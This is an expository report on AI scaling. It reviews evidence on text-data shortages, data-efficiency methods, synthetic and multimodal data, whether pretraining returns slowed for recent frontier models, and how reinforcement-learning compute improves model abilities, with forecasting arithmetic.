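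Chai and Xiong found that when the amount of text was fixed, the best number of passes over it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the text grew along with the model, the best number barely changed. The damage from repetition depends on the number of extra passes divided by the number of distinct tokens per parameter, so the same number of passes would do more damage if developers kept enlarging models after running out of new text.

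With a fixed amount of text, the best use of additional compute was to increase the model's size and the number of passes together, but only up to a point. For 500 million tokens, the fitted curves predicted the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes. Training that model takes roughly 40 times as much compute as the best single pass over the same text, and using even more compute raised the predicted loss. Compute for pretraining has been growing fourfold a year, so a developer who ran out of text would reach such a limit in less than three years. This estimate extrapolates very far, because the largest model in these fits had 361 million parameters. It also assumes ordinary training settings, which developers can change.

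### Learning more from each token

Kim and colleagues asked how well a developer could do with a fixed amount of text and no limit on compute. They used only 200 million tokens of web text so that they had enough compute to train models far too large for that dataset. With standard settings, the loss eventually rose as they added passes over the text or parameters, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

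Much stronger weight decay fixed this. Weight decay pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training, which makes it harder for the model to memorise its training text. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one, and with it the loss kept falling as the models grew. The best single model performed as well as the standard method would have with 2.09 times as much text.

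The researchers gained more from ensembling, training several models separately and averaging their predictions. The models start from different random values and read the text in different orders, so they may pick up different patterns. An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard method given 3.75 times as much text. By extending the curves to infinitely many, infinitely large models, the researchers estimated that this multiple could reach at most 5.17.

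The 3.75 figure is safer because it comes from an ensemble that was actually trained. If it carried over to frontier models, it would give developers another year and a half. But the ensemble has 7 billion parameters for 200 million tokens, about 700 times the 10 million parameters that the usual ratio would suggest. No developer can afford to make a frontier model that much larger than usual, so the near-term gain would be smaller. The experiments also used at most 1.6 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of the 15 trillion that Llama 3 used, though the advantage held at every size tested and the fitted curves suggest that it would continue.

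A smaller model can keep most of an ensemble's gains and take less compute to run. The researchers had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a single model, one eighth the ensemble's size, on a mixture of that text and the original text. This model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best ordinary model of its own size.

They also tested the methods by training an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models, trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for an ordinary run on the full 73 billion tokens. Kim and colleagues describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but part of it came from a smaller batch size, meaning the model read less text between adjustments. That change alone raised accuracy on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%,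 and the run on 73 billion tokens did not use it.

A method that takes less compute gives a smaller gain. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) hid random parts of the input during training while the model still predicted the next token. This helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text, which would cover less than four months of growth in demand, and it adds no compute when the model is used. They also argue that the standard scaling law is wrong for repeated text, because it treats the effects of model size and text as separate when each depends on the other. The earlier estimate that unlimited compute on fixed text is worth at most a 51-fold increase is therefore best treated as a rough illustration.

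Villalobos and colleagues thought that improvements of this kind might come fast enough to make up for the shortage. Better algorithms had been cutting the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and some of that gain came from using data more efficiently. Nobody knows how much, but forecasting models already include it in the growth of software efficiency, so a forecaster who adds all of it again to offset a shortage would be too optimistic.

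### Images, video and private text

Developers already train their main models on images, audio and video as well as text. Villalobos and colleagues put the world's images at the equivalent of 300 trillion text tokens and its video at 1,350 trillion. Adding these to the 510 trillion tokens of indexed text gives about four times as much data as text alone, which they concluded wouldn't prevent a bottleneck. But in *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI thinks such data might multiply the stock by ten or more, enough for datasets to keep growing until 2030.

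The difference between a fourfold and a tenfold increase matters less than it seems, since the first adds 1.6 years and the second 2.6. Both multiples depend on how one converts images into tokens, and neither measures how much a model learns from them. A second of video may contain thousands of tokens, yet a model may learn very little about mathematics or programming from it. *AI in 2030* notes that models were still below human performance on visual questions simpler than the text questions they could answer, and expresses doubt that developers will keep adding such data if it doesn't improve valuable abilities.

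There is better evidence that computer code can replace some ordinary text. Muennighoff and colleagues trained models with 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens, replacing part of the text with Python code. Scores on 19 language tasks did not fall until code made up more than half of the data, and then they fell quickly. But the supply of code is also limited, and these models were much smaller than today's.

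Private text is more plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging services each hold around a quadrillion tokens. Adding these to the public web would bring the total to about 3 quadrillion and delay the bottleneck by a year and a half. But they expect developers to get much less. Using private messages would seriously violate people's privacy and would probably lead to lawsuits. Social media posts are lower in quality than ordinary web pages and are divided among competing companies, so no single developer could use them all.

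In *No, AI hasn't run out of data*, OpenMined estimates that developers have used less than 0.01% of all data, and says much of the rest is in places such as hospitals, insurers and biobanks. Its "all data" includes genomes and readings from wearable devices. Such records could be valuable for a medical model, but they are a poor substitute for the varied text that pretraining uses.

Even large new collections of good text are small compared with the datasets used to train large models. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) released about 983,000 public-domain volumes from Harvard's library, totaling 242 billion tokens, which is less than 2% of what Llama 3 was trained on. The books may still be more useful than their token count suggests, because most are over 100,000 tokens long, and long documents help teach a model to keep track of long contexts.

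Developers could also pay people to write. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. They considered this uneconomical for general pretraining, although it can make sense for small amounts of specialist text.

### Text written by models

Models can produce almost any amount of text. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion words a day, or 36 trillion a year, more than twice the size of Llama 3's training set. But a model can only write from what it has already learned, so its output may contain little new information for training the next model.

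Training on generated text can also do harm. If developers train each new model on the previous model's output, the text becomes more uniform and less realistic. Rare facts and unusual phrasings turn up less often in a model's output than in human writing, so each generation has fewer examples of them to learn from. This problem, called model collapse, is a risk mainly when generated text replaces human text over several generations. Villalobos and colleagues cite studies in which developers reduced it by keeping human text in the mixture or by making the training data more varied.

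Kim and colleagues tested one round of training on model-generated text. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on their 200 million tokens, had it generate more text, and trained a new model of the same size on both. The new model did not collapse, and its loss was about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary model of its size. That equals their estimate for an infinitely large single model with stronger weight decay. The generated text cannot have contained any facts that were missing from the original, so the second model must have learned more from the same information. The researchers suggest that training a model on its predecessor's output works like ensembling two models. If so, much of this gain overlaps with the gain from ensembling, and a forecast that multiplied the two would count the overlap twice.

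Synthetic text can add new information when something outside the model checks it. On checkable tasks, developers can discard the failures and train on the rest. *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, generated trillions of tokens for reinforcement learning from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems. At that ratio, the supply of human text hardly limits training.

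A program can't check most other writing this way. Another model can judge it, but that model may share the first one's mistakes, and Epoch AI considers it uncertain how broad or lasting the benefits will be. The shortage of text may therefore have little effect on progress in coding but slow progress in areas where a program can't check the answer. An Automated Coder depends mostly on skills that a program can check, while a Superhuman AI Researcher also needs research taste, for which good training data is much harder to generate.

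## Whether the data shortage has slowed new models

If a shortage of text is slowing pretraining, newer models should gain less from pretraining than earlier ones did. Many people saw the first sign of this in GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) calls GPT‑4.5 the company's largest model and credits its gains to more compute and data, along with changes to its architecture and optimisation. It was not a reasoning model. OpenAI didn't publish the model's training compute. But according to *GPT 4.5*, a blogger's annotated extracts from a talk that April, OpenAI staff said each whole GPT version number stands for a hundredfold increase in scale. This suggests that GPT‑4.5, half a version after GPT‑4, used about ten times as much compute.

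OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-4o, its existing general-purpose model, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
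| Freelance programming jobs (SWE-Lancer Diamond) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, and human testers preferred its answers 57% to 63% of the time, depending on the type of question. But o3-mini was far better at mathematics and at fixing software bugs, and GPT-4.5 cost developers 10 to 15 times as much to use as GPT-4o.

GPT-4.5 was poorly received. Axios wrote on release day that pretraining had "begun to offer diminishing returns" (*OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet*, 2025). Campus Technology reported that OpenAI said the model did not qualify as a "frontier model" (*OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview*, 2025). The Decoder, in *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*, noted that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in many areas, although it described that model as significantly smaller.

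Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told Kantrowitz (2025, *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*) that adding similar amounts of compute and data brought the same returns as before.

Chen and the critics could both be right, because a model can perform exactly as a scaling law predicts and still be poor value. Under the scaling law that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted, ten times the compute, with enough text, removes about a third of the loss that training can still remove. That proportion is the same at every scale, but each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and removes less loss, because less remains.

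*Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* tested Chen's claim from outside OpenAI. It used eight Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute, then predicted the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The actual gain was at least as large as predicted. However, Meta released the eight models within eight months, so their algorithms differ little, while OpenAI had almost two years after GPT-4 to improve its methods. Those improvements alone should have put GPT-4.5 above the prediction. The result makes a collapse in returns unlikely, but compute alone may still have raised scores somewhat less than before.

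### Why GPT-5 used less compute

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, whereas every earlier GPT model had used more than its predecessor.

Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training had become a much better use of money than pretraining. Until about September 2024, most developers used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reinforcement learning (RL) methods then made tripling the small post-training budget at least as useful as tripling the large pretraining budget. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer using these methods could cut pretraining tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training matches one that previously needed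 $200 million of pretraining and the same amount of post-training.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but RL requires many experiments, which take more time and chips with a larger model. OpenAI would also have had to create the training data, and it had little time because Anthropic's models were ahead in coding. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and projects $9 billion for 2025, so the smaller final run doesn't mean that OpenAI had cut back on development.

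### Four explanations and what they predict

OpenAI may have lacked enough good text for a larger run. Bell recounts in *The Pre-Training Wall and the Treadmill After It* that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had told a conference audience that pretraining as people knew it would end because there is only one internet. In their April 2025 talk, OpenAI's staff said they became "much more data bound" with GPT-4.5 for some aspects of the data. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* also quotes them as saying that compute no longer limited the best models they could produce.

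This is the strongest direct evidence of a shortage, since it comes from people who trained the model. But they were referring only to some aspects of the data. The largest datasets in 2024 were a small fraction of the stock of public text that Villalobos and colleagues estimated, so OpenAI can't have been close to using it all. If good text was the constraint, later models should improve mainly because developers use data more efficiently, and making the models larger should help little.

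Larger models may have started to gain less from scale even with enough text. If so, later large models should disappoint too, and two models from 2025 fit this prediction. Epoch AI reports that Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times as much training compute as GPT-4 but didn't clearly beat the best models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI's Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any model before it but was not markedly better than smaller rivals. The article also gives another possible reason for this, that xAI relied on sheer compute and lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

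OpenAI had too few chips to spare for a model with a hundred times GPT-4's compute, which would have needed about 10²⁷ operations. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs, the chips used for training, at the start of 2025. Transformer calculates that such a run would have tied up about half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that experiments took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. Even GPT-4.5 was too large to train on any one of OpenAI's clusters, so its engineers spread the training over several.

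If chips were the constraint, larger runs should return as new data centres open, and the resulting models should improve about as much as scaling laws predict. You expected no new run of 10²⁷ operations before 2027. But a lack of chips alone can't explain why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had already completed a run of that size.

Epoch AI's explanation accounts for the decrease in training compute, but it also predicts that RL's advantage over pretraining will end. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months. Tripling either budget would then cost the same, and pretraining could again be worth the money. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless shortages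 of text or training environments prevented this. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), likewise took GPT-5 as some evidence that OpenAI saw weak returns from pretraining compared with RL.

### Gemini 3 and Claude Mythos Preview

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. Oriol Vinyals, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, attributed its gains to better pretraining and post-training. He called the improvement in pretraining "a drastic jump", as large as any his team had seen, and said there were "no walls in sight" (post reproduced in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*).

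Vinyals was promoting his employer's product, but his statement is still evidence against a general fall in the returns to pretraining. It is weaker evidence about scale, because better pretraining can mean a larger model, more text, better text or better algorithms, and he did not say which of these mattered. Outsiders disagreed about the model's size. Kellogg thought Gemini 3 was much larger than its predecessor because it answers factual questions very accurately, and this accuracy rises with size among models whose size is public. *Gemini 3 proves pretraining scaling laws intact* says instead that both models have one trillion parameters. If that is right, the jump came from something other than model size, perhaps the kind of data efficiency that OpenAI's staff were hoping for.

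Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that AECI, the company's version of the ECI, rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to this model as it had before, depending on where the later period starts. The error bars are large because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure the model well. Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from AI. It withholds the details and does not say whether the research concerned pretraining or RL.

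Outsiders suspect that pretraining played a large part. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Greenblatt expected larger or better pretraining to be driving much of the progress, and speculated from Anthropic's total supply of compute that Mythos Preview took about 10²⁷ operations. The article notes that such a run would roughly match the long-term trend in training compute. It would also mean that the next large run came about a year earlier than You had expected. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports a price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. That is what one would expect for a large model, but prices also depend on chips and profit margins.

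A comparison with Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, gives some support to this view. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* includes Anthropic's figures for both models relative to the earlier trend of 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend, or about five months ahead, while Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it, or about four weeks ahead. According to leaked information, Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of models larger than the Opus models, so its size could explain much of the difference. However, Opus 4.7 may also have been too far along in training to benefit from the same research.

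These results best fit the view that spending on RL brought better returns for a while and that a lack of chips limited how much OpenAI could do at once. They make a lasting fall in returns to pretraining less likely. They don't rule out a text shortage, since developers may have avoided its effects with better filtering, synthetic text or more efficient algorithms. However, METR later found no clear data bottleneck at Anthropic. The steady rise of the ECI doesn't rule out a shortage either, because gains from RL could have hidden a slowdown in pretraining.

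### Turning a slowdown into a delay

A forecaster who does expect a slowdown has to estimate how much of current progress comes from pretraining and how much of that the shortage will remove:

time to target = gap ÷ [*g* × (1 − *s* × *r*)]

Here *g* is the current yearly gain, *s* is the share of that gain that comes from pretraining, and *r* is the fraction of pretraining's contribution that disappears.

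As an illustration, suppose that half of the ECI's present growth of 15 points a year comes from pretraining and that a shortage halves this contribution. Pretraining then adds 3.75 points a year instead of 7.5, and total progress falls to 11.25 points. A target 30 points away takes 2.7 years instead of 2.0, a delay of eight months. The same calculation with other invented shares gives a wide range:

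| Share of progress from pretraining | Years to gain 30 points if half of its contribution disappears | Years if all of it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 75% | 3.2 | 8.0 |

The delay also depends on when the slowdown starts. If progress in the first example continues at 15 points for another year and then slows, reaching the target takes 2.3 years. If the shortage had already slowed pretraining before the forecaster measured the 15 points, the estimate of 2.0 years needs no correction.

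The calculation treats pretraining and RL as separate contributions, which is probably too optimistic. Chen told Kantrowitz that a model needs knowledge from pretraining before it can learn to reason, so weaker pretraining could reduce the gains from RL too. Slower progress would also delay when AI starts to speed up research, an effect the calculation omits but the full forecasting models include.

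### What developers don't disclose

Outsiders can't measure *s* or *r*, because developers don't publish how much text or training compute their leading models use. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Anthropic names the kinds of data it used for Mythos Preview, including public web pages, private datasets and text from other models, but gives no amounts. Estimates for the same training run can differ tenfold. Transformer reports that some people say xAI did a run of 10²⁷ operations, while others put it closer to 10²⁶.

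Even a published compute figure could be hard to interpret. Epoch AI points out that if a developer uses a large model to write training text for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the compute for the large model should count towards the smaller one's total. Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 is an estimate, and outsiders can test its forecast for GPT-6 only by making another estimate.

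## How ability grows with reinforcement-learning compute

Developers moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning (RL) because it produced larger improvements there. A forecaster who extrapolates recent progress has to judge how long RL will keep producing such improvements, which depends on how much a model gains from additional RL compute and how fast developers can keep adding it.

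### One training step

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, start from a method close to GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which many developers use. In each step, the model attempts 48 mathematics problems 16 times each. Its attempts at the same problem differ because it picks tokens partly at random. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a mark, for example 1 or 0. The software then calculates how each attempt did relative to the others at the same problem:

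advantage = (mark − group's average mark) ÷ standard deviation of the group's marks

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training slightly raises the probability of every token in the correct attempts and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to the advantage. A cap on these changes keeps a few lucky attempts from altering the model too much. The adjusted model then makes the next set of attempts.

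Rare successes have a larger effect. If only 1 of the 16 attempts is correct, its advantage is +3.9. If all 16 get the same mark, every advantage is zero and the compute is wasted.

This method doesn't identify which part of an attempt earned the mark. A wrong answer may come from one slip at the end of otherwise good reasoning, yet training makes all of that reasoning less likely. These errors in assigning credit average out only over many attempts.

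### How much one mark can teach

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argues that reinforcement learning gives a model very little information for the compute it uses. He presents supporting figures in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025).

In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. Ord estimates that a token carries at most 16 bits of information early on and about 3 bits for most of training, when the model can already guess much of what comes next. In RL, a reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets a single mark. A pass-or-fail mark carries at most one bit:

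information = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success. The mark provides 1 bit of information when *p* is 50%, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%, because a more predictable result provides less information. Per token, pretraining therefore provides at least 30,000 times as much information as RL on a long mathematics problem. For software tasks on which the model writes a million tokens, the ratio is at least 3 million.

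Ord points out several weaknesses in his own argument. The figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less from either kind of training. Much web text is of little use, whereas it nearly always matters whether an attempt succeeded. Developers can also reward partial success. According to *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026), they can have another model score the intermediate reasoning, but this takes more compute.

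A little information may also be enough to improve a model a lot. If a model can already approach a type of problem in a thousand ways, ten bits can identify the best one. This would explain how RL could achieve so much despite Ord's ratios. Ord instead suggests that RL teaches skills in depth but across a narrower range. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that developers had no particular interest in, so models improved at things nobody had planned. If RL mainly improves what developers train for, higher scores on checkable tasks will be a weaker sign of progress in research.

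### The S-shaped curve

Counting bits doesn't show how quickly scores rise, so Khatri and colleagues measured it. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. The scores followed an S-shaped curve:

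score = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid / *C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the starting score and *C* is the RL compute so far. *A* is the ceiling, the score the model would approach with unlimited compute. *C*mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* is the steepness of the curve. The table shows a model that starts at 0.20 and has a ceiling of 0.60.

| RL compute relative to the midpoint | Score with steepness 1 | Score with steepness 2 |
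|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With a steepness of 1, the score near the midpoint rises by about 0.23 for each tenfold increase in compute. A forecaster who saw only that part of the curve and extended it in a straight line would predict 0.63 at ten times the compute and 0.86 at a hundred times, both above the ceiling.

In their largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the scores up to 100,000. This makes RL more predictable, at least when the model and training problems are fixed and the test problems resemble the training problems.

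The ceiling depended on how the researchers trained the model. Calculating the model's last layer with greater numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and replacing the formula that turns advantages into adjustments also raised it considerably. Allowing attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, as did using larger batches of problems. A much larger model also had a higher ceiling, and it beat the small model's performance with one sixth of the RL compute. Changing how the advantages were scaled mostly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling.

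The exact effect of each choice is less certain than these comparisons suggest. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid them one at a time. Most of these changes hardly moved the ceiling, so no single choice seems essential once the others are in place. The overall result still matters for forecasts because, even if one run levels off, the next can reach a higher ceiling with a better method or a larger model.

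### What studies from 2026 add

Two companies have since reported steady gains from much longer training. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows scores rising linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps, so each tenfold increase in steps adds the same amount. Accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks not used in training. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes similar gains over thousands of steps for a model that had seen no examples of written-out reasoning before RL.

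Both companies were presenting their own products, and a straight line doesn't show that the ceiling is far away, because the middle of an S-curve is almost straight. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether early results can distinguish a straight line from an S-curve. They trained two versions of Qwen3-14B, an open model, for 200 steps and found that both kinds of curve fitted the scores almost perfectly. They then continued training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The version trained only on mathematics stayed close to the straight line, while the version trained on mathematics and code levelled off, as the S-curve predicted. Predictions held up well for mathematics tests but were less reliable for coding and planning.

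The returns to RL also depend on pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this in chess, where the researchers had enough compute to vary both stages. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then trained them with RL on puzzles. The better a model predicted human moves before RL, the more puzzles it tended to solve after a given amount of RL, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.99. Models pretrained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The researchers found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text.

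This supports the claim by OpenAI's Mark Chen that reasoning needs knowledge from pretraining. If it holds for frontier models, a shortage of text would also reduce how much ability each increase in RL compute adds.

Shen and colleagues also estimated what share of a fixed amount of compute should go to RL. The best share rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. These percentages may not carry over to frontier models, which are much larger and do much more than play chess. The upward trend is more informative, and it suggests that developers were right to give RL a growing share.

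### The end of the cheap catch-up

RL compute could grow quickly at first because developers were using so little of it. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, made its large gains without much more training compute. Its successor, o3, came out four months later and used ten times as much compute for reasoning training. In 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* pointed out that this pace could continue only while RL was a small part of total training compute.

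Each row of the table has ten times as much RL compute as the row before, with pretraining compute held constant.

| RL compute as a share of pretraining compute | Total compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase over the row before |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.1-fold |
| 100% | 2.00 | 1.8-fold |
| 1,000% | 11.00 | 5.5-fold |

Once RL takes up much of the budget, it can grow only about as fast as total training compute. Epoch AI put that growth at fourfold a year, which is 0.6 of a tenfold increase. Growing tenfold every four months gives three tenfold increases a year. If every tenfold increase adds the same amount to the score, slowing from that pace to fourfold a year cuts the yearly gain from additional RL compute by 80%.

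Epoch AI expected this to happen within about a year if RL was using more than a thousandth of the compute of the largest training runs. It had little evidence about how much compute RL was using. Its best-documented case was DeepSeek-R1, which scored about as well as o1 and used an estimated 20% as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues give 3.75% for R1-Zero, a related model. At the earlier pace, RL compute would match pretraining compute in just under six months starting from 3.75%, or in less than three months starting from 20%.

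In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that it had trained Grok 4 with about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. In October, Ord wrote in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He thought RL compute might grow tenfold once more at an acceptable price.

The best models have kept improving since then. Epoch AI reports that the top score on its Capabilities Index has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. This is evidence against a sharp slowdown in overall progress as soon as the catch-up ended, but it is only weak evidence about RL itself. Better RL methods or larger pretraining runs may have made up for smaller gains from scaling RL. Larger pretraining runs would also have let companies use more RL compute without raising its share of the total. Anthropic's Claude Mythos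 Preview may be an example, if Ryan Greenblatt's guess of 10²⁷ operations is right.

### Ord's estimate of the returns

Ord also used charts that OpenAI published for o1 to estimate how much performance improves with RL compute. The charts plot the model's score on a mathematics competition against the compute used for RL and against the compute used to answer. Using 100 times as much compute to answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take 10,000 times as much compute. A later chart for o3 is roughly consistent with this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% with 10,000 times as much RL compute.

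Ord then compared RL with the jump from one GPT version to the next, which took a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. Other researchers had estimated that achieving the same improvement by using more compute to generate answers takes about 1,000 times as much. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as that, it would take a million times as much RL compute. Such an increase was possible when RL used very little compute, but RL now accounts for half of total training compute. Ord calculates that another millionfold increase would require five data centres for every chip that xAI used for Grok 4. He concludes that RL alone can't feasibly provide another improvement of that size.

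Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes Ord's slope estimates because OpenAI had removed the compute figures from the o1 charts and Ord read the slopes from only a few points. Better RL methods can also make the curve steeper. Epoch AI notes that ScaleRL has more than twice the slope of GRPO in Khatri and colleagues' comparison, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small part of the cost.

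The estimate depends heavily on this slope. If the slope doubled, going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much RL compute instead of 10,000 times. Ord's figure is therefore a poor guide to what RL will achieve with new methods. But his argument about the budget doesn't depend on the slope, because repeating the earlier increases would cost more for a developer that already uses half its training compute for RL.

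### New abilities or more reliable ones

Forecasters would have more reason to expect RL gains to continue if RL taught models to do things they couldn't do before. Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@*k* is the share of problems it solves at least once in *k* attempts. If its chance of solving a problem on each attempt is *p*, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

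RL can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@1024. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 95% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 25.5% to 47.5%. But given 1,024 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. The model before RL (the base model) could already produce the solutions it wrote after RL, and the range of problems it could solve often narrowed as training continued. They concluded that the base model sets an upper limit on what current RL methods can achieve. Training on a stronger model's answers, however, could add new ways of reasoning.

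The main reply came from a 2025 study of longer training, ProRL, in which Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks. According to Khatri and colleagues, the model found solution strategies that the base model lacked. Meta also reports that Muse Spark's pass@16 rose along with its pass@1, but these results were on the training tasks, and 16 attempts are too few to reveal very rare abilities.

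Cheng and colleagues found both effects in their own experiments. RL usually raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But on a planning task that the base model rarely solved, RL raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On a set of 240 questions, the average number of different strategies a model used per question fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 after, yet 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question.

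The base model may already use those strategies, but rarely. If it uses a strategy in 1% of attempts, there is an 85% chance that the strategy won't appear in 16 attempts. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that RL can widen the range of problems a model solves within a given number of attempts just by making rare strategies more common.

Researchers can see RL's effects more directly in chess, because they can calculate the probability a model assigns to every legal move. On easy puzzles, Shen and colleagues found that RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability to one of the model's top three choices. It also strengthened wrong moves, which helps explain why pass@16 hardly improved in the larger models.

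The evidence best fits the view that RL makes rare abilities usable, and whether it also creates new ones remains open. The distinction matters less than it seems for many forecasts, because a model can gain a much longer time horizon without learning any new kind of step. If it gets each step of a 100-step task right 99% of the time, it completes the task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the task 90% of the time. But research may require ideas that a base model would almost never produce, and if RL only strengthens existing abilities, those ideas have to come from better pretraining or another source.

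### Training environments as a second data limit

Developers need new tasks as their models improve. Khatri and colleagues, for example, dropped a problem once their model solved it at least 90% of the time. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* notes that test suites for AI agents, which use tools over many steps, usually contain a few dozen to a few hundred handmade tasks, enough to measure a model but far too few to train one.

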